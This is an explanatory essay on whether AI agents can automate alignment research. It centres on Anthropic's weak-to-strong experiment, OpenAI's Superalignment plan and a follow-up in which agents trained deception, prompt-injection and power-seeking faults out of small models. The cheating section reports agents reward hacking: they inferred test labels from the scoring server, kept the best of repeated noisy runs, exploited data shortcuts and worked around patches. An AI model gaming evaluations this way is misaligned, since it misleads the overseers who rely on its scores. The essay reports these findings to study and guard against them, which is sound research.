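# Can AI automate alignment research, and does that mean superintelligence is near?

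## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and of checking that they do. It differs from competence and morality because it concerns what a system tries to do. An aligned system may still fail because it is not capable enough, and it may do harm if its user wants harm. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), from the news site Transformer, gives the example of a system that runs a phishing attack for a scammer. Until recently, people did nearly all alignment research. AI agents, which are language models that can run code, use tools and work for hours without further instructions, now do some of it. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little or no human direction.

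The AI company Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that nine AI agents, all copies of its model Claude, far outscored two of the company's human researchers on one problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Can such agents do alignment research in general? If they can, does that mean superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks) is near?

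Anthropic wrote that its result was "certainly not a sign" that its models had become general-purpose alignment scientists. Its researchers had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, used the alignment experiment as evidence in a larger argument. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more that AI systems will be able to build their own successors, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. The experiment is one of many pieces of evidence in the paper, and most of the others are tests of coding and engineering. Clark conceded that the experiment was small and that its methods had not yet worked on a production model, but gave it weight because AI systems had also started out weak on the other tests and then improved dramatically within months or a year.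 Clark wrote that AI could already automate much or perhaps all of AI engineering, but that it was not yet clear how much of AI research it could automate.

### What alignment researchers do all day

A researcher might worry that a model behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. To study this, someone first has to decide that the worry deserves attention ahead of all the others. They then have to turn it into an answerable question, which means defining the bad behaviour precisely enough to write a test for it and having grounds to trust that the test measures the right thing. Next, they have to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results. Finally, they have to argue what the results imply for a model not yet released.

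In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the researcher David Africa (2026) divides alignment research roughly into four kinds of work. "Specified technical execution" includes running a standard set of tests on a new model. Open-ended technical work includes working out what a pattern inside a neural network represents. Formalisation means making a vague concern exact, for instance by defining what it would mean for one model to align its successor, in enough detail to write the procedure down. Strategic judgement includes weighing scattered evidence to decide how far to trust a model. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all specified technical execution within 6 to 12 months, but expected no step change in formalisation within 18 months.

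Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude already did much of the team's execution, writing almost all of its research code, running standard workflows mostly by itself and doing most of the transcript reading. Decisions that call for "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying, took up only a very small fraction of the team's time. Africa, however, holds that formalisation is the main bottleneck. Both claims can be true, because a decision that takes an afternoon can determine whether the next month of experiments is worth running.

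### Work that a program can score, and work that it cannot

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the nine-agent experiment, describes the experiment's problem as outcome-gradable, which means that a program can score the result automatically, without anyone judging the reasoning behind it. Most of today's alignment research lacks this property, according to the paper, but some other problems have it. For example, public benchmarks exist for deception and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on failures of this sort in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* because success on them is measurable. They contrast these failures with problems like scalable oversight, the search for ways to use AI help in judging work that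 people cannot judge well alone.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, it is hard to write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but anyone can tell whether a picture shows one. The problem is with hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judges cannot reliably tell good work from bad.

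Capabilities research, which aims to make AI more able, has fewer fuzzy tasks than alignment research. A developer trains a model, runs a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but cannot safely give it that chance. Researchers therefore rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and must judge how much the results imply about what a powerful model would do.

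In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes three kinds of research. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a metric improved. In "normal science", people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. In conceptual research, people can do little except think the argument through. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, which people have a decent record of judging. So the lack of an automatic score does not by itself prevent an agent from doing a task. Without a score, though, the agent cannot test one idea after another against a number, which is how Anthropic's nine agents worked.

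Whether a task is outcome-gradable also depends partly on how people set it up. Leike suggests that where no metric exists, researchers could write a scoring rubric, let agents optimise against it, and keep refining it until it is hard to game. The difficulty then lies in writing the rubric. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the scarce skill in alignment research to become designing evaluations, rather than having ideas and carrying them out.

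### The Superalignment plan

The best-known plan for automating alignment research is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. They reasoned that existing methods depend on people supervising a model's work, which people will not be able to do reliably for systems much smarter than they are. So the team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align more capable systems step by step.

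The first such researcher would itself have to be aligned, and OpenAI described three kinds of work to achieve this. The team would train it using AI systems that help people judge other AI systems, and would study how training on tasks people can judge carries over to tasks they can't. The team would then check the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and test whether its methods detected them.

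In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Leike explained that automation would proceed task by task, not person by person, and that getting a lot of work out of the system would mean automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people still do a share *s* of the work, and the automated remainder takes no time, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/*s*. That is 10 when people keep a tenth of the work, 100 when they keep a hundredth and 1,000 when they keep a thousandth. The tasks that take longest to automate therefore limit the gain. Leike expected the machine learning field to automate the design and running of ordinary experiments anyway. The Superalignment team's job was to automate the rest, including working out which experiments would make progress on alignment. Leike granted that researchers disagreed about what good alignment research looks like, but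 put some hope in the principle that judging research is easier than producing it.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group, by then about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said that the team never got anything close to the promised share and that company leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This history is weak evidence about the idea of automating alignment research, since the team never had the resources for its more ambitious projects.

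Later that month Leike joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission", according to a post quoted by Fortune (2024). The new team's subjects included automated alignment research. Leike also co-authored the nine-agent experiment with four other people, so the experiment follows fairly directly from the OpenAI plan. The plan's original four years end in mid-2027. In January 2026 Leike described the automated alignment researcher as "in sight", and in the same essay admitted to little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks after working on them for a good part of 2025.

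### Levels of automation

AI "doing" alignment research can mean several things, depending on who invents the method for making a model safe and how people check it. *Automation collapse* (Irving, Korbak and Hilton, 2024) sets out three levels of automation and mentions a fourth.

At level 1, humans design the overall method and AI fills in the details. Researchers might decide to describe what every neuron in a network responds to, and have a language model write the descriptions. Transformer classifies the safety tools that AI companies already used, such as automated monitors and auditing agents, as level 1.

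At level 2, AI explores possible methods and humans judge them by their results. The nine-agent experiment belongs at this level because the agents devised training methods, which were ranked by their scores on test data.

Level 3 adds human checking of the method itself. An agent might invent a new kind of experiment that seems to catch a model misbehaving, and people would have to work out whether the experiment was fair. Irving, Korbak and Hilton describe an unfair one, in which an agent could keep rewording a harmless prompt until the model misbehaved, then present the result as evidence of misalignment, though that wording would hardly ever come up in practice. Anthropic's experiment also involved a little of this checking. Wen and colleagues read the agents' methods and found that understanding them took far less time than inventing them would have.

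At level 4, people trust the AI's assessment of whether its work is correct, so they no longer check the work themselves. A company at this level might release a new model because an older model had rated the new one as safe.

The "collapse" in the essay's title is a claim about checking AI research by its results alone. Suppose an AI designs a training method, and the resulting model passes every test. Confidence in the model now rests on the tests, so people need a good reason to believe that an unsafe model would have failed them. People have to find that reason themselves, and doing so takes much the same work as it would for a method they had written. The three authors grant that automation may still make the search for methods much faster, but people would still have to show that the whole arrangement is safe. The alternative is for people to check the AI's reasoning directly, which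 gets harder as the models and their experiments grow more sophisticated.

### From one result to superintelligence

Getting from the nine-agent experiment to the conclusion that superintelligence is near takes four inferences:

1. A higher score means a better method. The agents found something that works on the problem itself, and did not just fit one dataset or exploit a flaw in the scoring.
2. Success on scored problems shows ability on unscored ones, including those where human judges are unreliable.
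3. That ability speeds up AI research as a whole, and not only the parts that agents do well.
4. The speedup leads to superintelligence soon, within a few years and not decades.

Any of these can be false even if the others are true. Anthropic reported one reason to be cautious about scores: the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on a production model. Anthropic also suggested how agents could move from scored problems to unscored ones. If they found much better ways for a weak judge to train a strong model, developers could use those methods to train agents for fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. On how soon a speedup would matter, Leike told Filan in 2023 that large training runs usually take a few months, and that nobody knew how many easy gains in efficiency were left.

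AI research could speed up a great deal even if agents never became good at unscored alignment problems, so not every step in the list depends on the one before. Agents could automate capabilities research first, because so much of it can be scored numerically. Clark argues that the field mostly advances by scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and engineering a fix, and that little of this requires radical new ideas. If that is right, AI that cannot yet invent such ideas may still be able to advance its own development, though more slowly.

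Carlsmith is most frightened by the case in which AI labour massively accelerates capabilities while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. Leike was more hopeful in the interview with Filan, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so if automation helped both equally, alignment would gain more. The weak point is the assumption of equal help, since agents improve fastest where they have a reliable score to work against, and capabilities research has more such scores. Agents' poor performance on unscored alignment work is therefore not reassuring, because superintelligence could still arrive soon.

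## Claude agents and the weak-to-strong training problem

The problem Anthropic gave its agents comes from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Companies train chat models partly by having people compare two answers and making the model more likely to produce answers like the one they preferred. The team expected this method to break down once models became much more capable than their judges. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this situation in advance with a setup called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small language model stands in for the human judge and a larger one for the superhuman system. The small model labels a set of examples, getting many of them wrong, and the researchers train the large model on those labels and measure how good it becomes.

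The student might outdo its teacher because a large model has already learned a great deal from the text it first trained on. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has information about whether a piece of code does what the user asked for, and the teacher's labels only need to draw that information out. But training on flawed labels could also teach the student to copy the teacher, including its mistakes.

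Burns and colleagues found that this does happen, up to a point. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, plain training on its labels closed about half the gap between the two. Adding a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers brought this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer, and no method worked in every setting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried a range of such methods in its report *weak to strong* and found possible signs of consistent improvement from only one. So the problem was still open when the Anthropic experiment began, and human researchers had made patchy progress on it.

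The analogy has known weaknesses. Today's models learned from text that people wrote, so they have already seen human-level work, but nobody will have written superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. Future models will also probably be very good at predicting what a human judge would say, including the judge's errors. They may therefore be more prone to mistakenly copying the judge than a student that has never seen its small teacher's errors.

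### Measuring the gap

The Anthropic experiment took its measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR), from the 2023 paper. PGR compares the accuracy of three models on the same test: the teacher, the student trained on the teacher's labels, and another copy of the large model trained on the correct labels, whose accuracy serves as the ceiling.

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

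If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.23. One that gets 79.4% right has recovered 19.4 points, a PGR of 0.97. A PGR of 0.97 shows that training on bad labels barely reduced the student's accuracy, but not how good the student is in absolute terms. A student that ends up worse than its teacher has a negative score. PGR is also more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap is narrow. One point of accuracy changes it by 0.05 in this example, but would change it by 0.2 if teacher and ceiling were only five points apart.

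Wen and colleagues picked two models with a substantial gap between them from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose parameters anyone can download. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. Both are tiny by commercial standards, which kept each training run under two hours and let the agents try a lot of ideas. The teacher still did better than guessing.

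The three datasets contain questions with two possible answers. The model decides which of two replies is better on the chat dataset, whether a solution is correct on the maths dataset, and whether a program is correct on the coding dataset. Each dataset has separate portions for training the teacher and the student, plus two test portions, one similar to the training data and one deliberately different. For maths, the deliberately different portion uses problems from recent rounds of the AIME, an American school competition. For coding, it uses harder problems than those in training.

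The researchers tried to remove shortcuts from this material. For example, they made correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty, since otherwise a model could score well by calling every solution to a hard problem wrong. Even so, only the chat dataset was reliable enough for the agents to work on. The researchers held out the other two to test whether methods found on chat would also work there.

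### Nine agents against two researchers

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with ready-made code for training and running models. They posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a common store, so any agent could build on another's work. None of them had the correct labels. To test an idea, an agent trained a student, collected its predictions on the test questions and sent them to a separate server, which returned a PGR. Agents could do this as many times as they wanted.

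Two of the paper's authors supplied the human baseline before the agents started. They spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research:

- training the student on all the teacher's labels;
- training it only on the labels that the teacher was confident about;
- drawing answers out of the student with no teacher at all;
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

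The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day for all seven days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate paid to human participants in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, their time would have cost around $17,000. On those assumptions, the agents cost about the same as the researchers but worked far more hours.

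The researchers also tuned other people's published methods, while the agents could invent their own and started with working code for the methods the researchers had just finished tuning. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) accurately describes the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison".

One of the agents' simpler discoveries suggests that something other than a lack of inventiveness kept the human score low. The method trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. It scored 0.68, about three times the researchers' best score, but it is a modest variation on a method they had already tried, the second on their list. A few more weeks of human tuning would probably have found much of this improvement, and part of the 0.68 probably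 comes from picking the best of many noisy runs.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *takes on automating alignment*, argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That might be true, but people can't run that many experiments in five days, and the main practical reason to automate research is that agents can. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. The experiment is good evidence that agents can turn money into progress on this type of problem, but much weaker evidence that they have better ideas than human researchers.

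### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. One of these, "EM posterior", scored 0.78, and they later tried it on a production model. Its central idea is that the teacher is more reliable on some examples than on others, and that the untrained student's own predictions can help to show which.

Before any training, the method prompts the student to judge which of two replies is better, using three wordings and showing the replies in both orders. This gives six readings of how strongly the student favours one reply. The student's preference is probably informative if all six agree, and probably not if they scatter.

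Next, the method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on examples of each kind. It uses four clues: the teacher's confidence, which way the student leans on average, how much the student's readings vary, and whether student and teacher agree. Because no correct labels are available, the method searches for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable.

It then combines the student's and teacher's judgments using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. As an illustration, suppose the student gives a 70% chance that reply A is better, but the teacher chose B. On examples where the teacher is right 80% of the time, the chance that A is better drops to about 37%, so B is favored. On examples where the teacher is right only 55% of the time, it falls only to about 66%, so A is still favored. The resulting probabilities replace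 the teacher's labels, which only marked one reply as better.

Finally, the method trains the student on the corrected labels. The trained student's predictions are more accurate than the untrained student's, so the method uses them to re-estimate the teacher's errors, correct the labels again and retrain. It runs this loop twice. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation–maximisation, hence the "EM". At test time, the method uses only the student.

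None of these components is new to statistics, and a researcher who knew the literature on noisy labels could have combined them. Most of the agents' ideas were similarly intuitive and fairly simple, though the authors considered a few "alien". One of these keeps only the training examples whose labels fit the way the student internally groups similar texts, and it scored 0.75. Several successful methods came from directions the authors had expected to fail.

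### Why different starting points helped

The researchers gave each of the nine agents that reached 0.97 a different short, vague direction. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to change how much weight each training example carries. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes a third: "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". When Wen and colleagues ran another nine agents without such directions, progress was slower and the final score was lower, though Anthropic puts it at almost triple the human baseline of 0.23. The agents could therefore beat the baseline without directions, but the directions account for much of the gap between 0.23 and 0.97.

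Copies of one model tend to have the same first idea when given the same problem. To track this, the researchers had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families of method, then computed the Shannon entropy of the mix, a standard measure of variety. The entropy is about 3.2 bits if nine agents pursue nine different families, about 1 bit if they split five to four between two families, and zero if they all pursue the same one. Without assigned directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families, above all self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers call this "entropy collapse", and assigning directions largely prevented it. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has since studied the loss of variety among agents that write scientific proposals together.

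Vagueness also mattered. The researchers tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out, and this went much worse. The pool was again heavy with self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work, which an agent free to change course would have noticed early. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing also did harm, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had checked the assumption behind an idea. Without that workflow, they ran a quick, small test of the assumption first. These last two findings come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

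Wen and colleagues use these results to address research taste, which sceptics often say AI models lack. They argue that if taste means only picking directions that end up working, it is debatable whether anyone needs taste as opposed to diversity. They note that modelling the probability that each label is correct may sound very elegant and still perform worse than plain self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs. Anthropic similarly suggests that sheer volume might let agents "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with very good taste would have reached directly.

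The argument holds when trials are quick to run and a server can score them, as in this experiment. If each trial took a month of computing, or if judging the outcome were a matter of opinion, running many trials would be a poor substitute for knowing what to try. Even in this experiment, the agents relied on more than the number of trials. The authors contrast them with evolutionary search, which keeps and alters ideas based only on their scores. If an idea fails because training became numerically unstable, such a search may abandon the whole direction. An agent can read the training logs, find the fault and run the experiment again. This takes a modest kind of judgement, and some of the agents' success must be due to it.

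Humans also chose the agents' different research directions. Clark calls this the only meaningful role that people played in the research, and thinks the real threshold will come when machines can choose their own directions. This understates the human role, because people also picked the problem, built the datasets and the scoring server, and spent a good deal of effort on stopping the agents from cheating. Clark may also overstate the value of the directions. In the August 2026 follow-up, on different alignment problems, giving five agents five different human ideas to start from brought no improvement.

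### How far the methods carried over

A method that works on only one dataset is of little use, so the researchers took two methods the agents had found on chat data and applied them to maths and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods.

| Method | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring method on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| A second method | 0.75 | worse than no gain |

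The first method worked on both maths and coding, and its score of 0.47 on coding was still double the human baseline. The second failed on coding. The authors traced this to its heavy reliance on the student's own untrained answers, because the student was much worse at judging code than maths.

Even the good results call for caution. Weak-to-strong supervision assumes that nobody has the correct answers. The agents did not have them, but their server did, and every score it returned revealed a little about them. Adjusting a method's settings on a new dataset also requires scores. Someone supervising a superhuman system would have no such server, and would need a method that works with little or no adjustment. Burns and colleagues acknowledged the same difficulty in 2023. They had also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but they kept their largest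 model and about half of their language tasks out of that process.

In a harder test, the researchers tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's production models. They used a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and the company's own training systems. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, a difference small enough to be noise.

Accounts differ on which method this trial tested. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed in production. The technical paper identifies it as EM posterior, which scored 0.78 on chat. A different method scored 0.97, and Anthropic has not reported trying that one on a production model. The trial therefore shows that one good method from the small models did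 not transfer, but leaves open whether the best one would.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the untrained student's preferences between replies, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. This explanation fits the method, which relies on those preferences to correct the teacher's labels. If the student rates the two replies as almost equally likely to be better, Bayes' rule returns roughly the teacher's label, and training on the "corrected" labels is much the same as training on the originals. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the student's preferences because they only asked it to answer A or B in a single word. Letting the model reason before it answered might have produced a stronger signal, but they did not try that.

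This account is plausible but untested. It also illustrates the researchers' broader worry that agents are particularly good at finding tricks that depend on the specific models and data they are working with. Model size could make the problem worse. Directions that involved reinforcement learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on the small models because those models were not capable enough, and might well have done better on large ones. An agent that searches on small models can therefore discard methods a company would want and keep some it can't use.

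### Cheating, and how to read the 0.97

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Wen and colleagues report four kinds.

Some agents found patterns in the data that revealed the answers. On maths, the most common answer to a problem was often right, so a student could choose it and ignore its teacher. Other agents exploited the randomness in training, which gives two runs of the same method slightly different scores. They could repeat a run and keep the highest score. Others used the scoring server's replies to work out the correct labels for a few test questions. On the coding dataset, agents tested the programs to see whether they worked, which made both teacher and student unnecessary.

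None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. When they patched the environment, the agents found ways around the patches. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks came back. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used hacks, so the 0.97 result did not come from a known hack.

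The score is still probably somewhat too high. The authors concede that unlimited scoring in effect made their test set a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods, and the method that scores best on such data has usually had some luck. If a method's true PGR is 0.70 and individual runs typically vary by 0.05, the best of 100 runs will be about 0.83 on average. The real noise may have been larger or smaller, but nine agents that share their results and can submit as often as they like are very good at finding the highest scores it produces.

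The deliberately different test questions don't reliably catch methods that rely on patterns in the data. On maths and coding, such methods did well on those questions too, because the same patterns were present there. The authors therefore recommend using an entirely new dataset to check any method that agents discover.

By that standard, the evidence for the best method is respectable. It scored 0.94 on maths, a dataset not used to discover it, and luck on the chat questions can't explain that. The complexity of the agents' methods also increased early on and then levelled off while scores kept rising. If the agents had been adding tricks to fit one test, we might expect complexity to have kept rising too. The agents almost certainly found methods much better than the human baseline for these two small models, but how much better is uncertain. The best method scored 0.47 on coding, which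 is as legitimate an estimate of its performance on new data as the 0.94 on maths.

### From having ideas to designing tests

If designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck, as Wen and colleagues expect, researchers now need data, models and metrics that agents can optimize against for a long time without overfitting, which means improving only on the test.

The researchers' own experience supports their claim. The agents found good methods in five days for $18,000. Building tests that the agents could not subvert was harder, and the researchers failed to do it on two of the three datasets, despite trying hard and knowing the problem well. They propose having agents work on several domains and datasets at once, then testing the best methods on new ones. The LessWrong post adds that researchers could keep the validation data where the model cannot reach it and plant traps that reveal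 cheating.

Some qualities that a good evaluation should capture are hard to score. A company wants to know whether a method uses its hardware efficiently and fits in with its existing systems, and the paper lists such considerations among the obstacles to using agents at production scale. The researchers also want people to keep understanding the results. People can understand them so far, but the researchers expect that agents judged only by a score will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to make their work legible.

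Kirgis and colleagues object instead that much AI research consists of choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising when an approach has failed and it is time to start again. They argue that agents cannot get better at these tasks by optimising a score. On this view, better evaluations would let agents work on a wider range of problems but would not help with a large part of research. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with work that has no score, but the methods found so far are not general enough to test that.

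Anthropic has published the code, datasets and baselines, so other groups can check the result without access to its internal systems. No independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026. The August follow-up doesn't count as one, because it shares two authors with the original experiment and uses different problems. The most useful replication would be fairly cheap. It would run the method that scored 0.97, with its settings fixed in advance, on new pairs of models and new datasets, with a single submission for each.

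## Agents that train misbehaviour out of other models

In August 2026 Anthropic had its agents work on faults that models already have, whereas weak-to-strong supervision prepares for models that do not exist yet. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of Claude agents a small model with a known fault and had them look for ways to train the fault out. This is the August follow-up mentioned earlier under its other title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

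The researchers chose ten faults that a deployed model might plausibly show, such as deception, and matched each one with an open model of two to seven billion parameters. They considered only models with room to improve on every benchmark for that fault, and picked the one with the most room. These models are easier to improve than a commercial model, whose developer has already dealt with the obvious problems.

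Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. The paper gives the total number of methods the agents proposed as 1,601, but its run-by-run counts add up to 1,660.

### One round of research

Before the agents propose anything, four other agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, survey the literature. Each covers one area, such as general safety training methods or why the failure arises. For every method it finds, it writes a short entry explaining the main idea, when the method should help and how to reproduce it. All the agents can read this survey and add to it later.

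A research agent starts a round by reading the survey and the leaderboard of results so far. It searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up the one it ranks highest as a short paper, complete except for results. In the paper, the agent has to explain why the failure arises and why the method should help, cite at least five earlier works, and give the training objective as an equation. The system freezes this text before training starts, so the agent can't change its reasoning afterwards to fit the outcome.

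Next, a monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or trains on text written by the agent or by a larger model. Without the rule about text, an agent could write thousands of well-behaved answers for the small model to copy, which would only show that Claude Opus 4.8 behaves well. Another monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any important way.

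The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submits it to a separate evaluator. The agent never sees the test questions, whereas agents in the weak-to-strong experiment submitted answers to them and could use the scores to work out some of the correct labels. The evaluator returns an overall score, a score for each benchmark, and a pass or fail on general ability. The result and its code go onto a shared forum, where any agent can build on them. The agent starts the next round in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has tried.

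One example is the winning method against deception, which targeted Gemma-2-2B. This model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia when simply asked, but it may give a different answer if the user offers a tip for a more welcome one, or if the prompt includes a document that says the capital is Sydney. The agent collected the model's answers to plain questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. A model trained only on such examples might learn to contradict every claim in a prompt, so the agent added pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the planted statement is true, and trained the model to affirm the true statements and correct the false ones. It also mixed in harmless formatting instructions for the model to follow. The training set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

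### The closed-fraction score

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the distance to a perfect score the training has covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agents' training, and the optimum is always 1. A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 0.6 of the gap, and the fraction is negative if the model gets worse. The formula has the same form as PGR, but its upper limit is a perfect score instead of a real model's accuracy, so a small model may be unable to reach it.

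Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on them. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. A method that closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0 has the same ordinary average as one that closes 0.4 on all three, but its geometric mean is 0 rather than 0.4. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline scores zero. The researchers wanted this because a method that improves one benchmark may have exploited a quirk in it, whereas one that improves several from different sources has more likely changed the model's behaviour.

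The agents made progress on all ten failures, as figures from Chen and colleagues show:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
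| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
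| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The percentages don't rank the failures by difficulty, since each row has its own benchmarks and often its own model.

Sycophancy had the lowest score even though the agents tried more methods on it than on anything else. To find out what makes a method work, the researchers repeated the sycophancy search with some techniques forbidden. When agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, their best method closed between 4.5% and 6% of the gap, depending on the data they could use. They reached 18.7% when they could also use self-distillation, which here means training a model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to each possible next word. The unrestricted agents reached 26.4% by adjusting the frozen copy's internal activity to push it away from sycophancy, then training the model to match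 it. Methods with larger training sets generally did not score better. These comparisons rest on one run each, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the choice of training objective mattered a good deal.

### Tests on material the agents never saw

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model on all ten of these benchmarks.

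That test was more demanding for some behaviours than for others. For prompt injection, the agents had worked with attacks on ordinary text prompts, while the held-out benchmark, InjecAgent, tests a model that is using tools. For power seeking, the held-out material was more text-adventure games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised against. For privacy, it was the section on European data protection law from a benchmark that they had also optimised against.

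The researchers also tested a leading method for each failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, sometimes from a different company, and the gains persisted. The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than a frontier model.

Finally, they ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in a target model, and a judge scores the worst thing the target does from 1 (safe) to 10. They had picked the methods for this stage by their held-out scores, so the audit was the only test not used to choose them. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure and at almost every conversation length.

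The audits found much more improvement on prompt injection than on deception. The score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 on prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 on deception. If a score of 1 counts as perfect, the winning methods closed 86% of the gap on prompt injection and 28% on deception. On the benchmarks, they had closed 79% and 82%. The deception method clearly helped, but anyone who saw only its benchmark result would expect a far more honest model than the audit found.

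For these two failures, the researchers also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard scored 5.4, about the same as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Most of the improvement had therefore been made by the middle of the leaderboard. Four methods on each of two failures are too few to establish whether climbing further helps much, and the researchers present this as a question. There may be a limit to what can be learned from the benchmarks, or models this small, trained this briefly, may be unable to become much safer.

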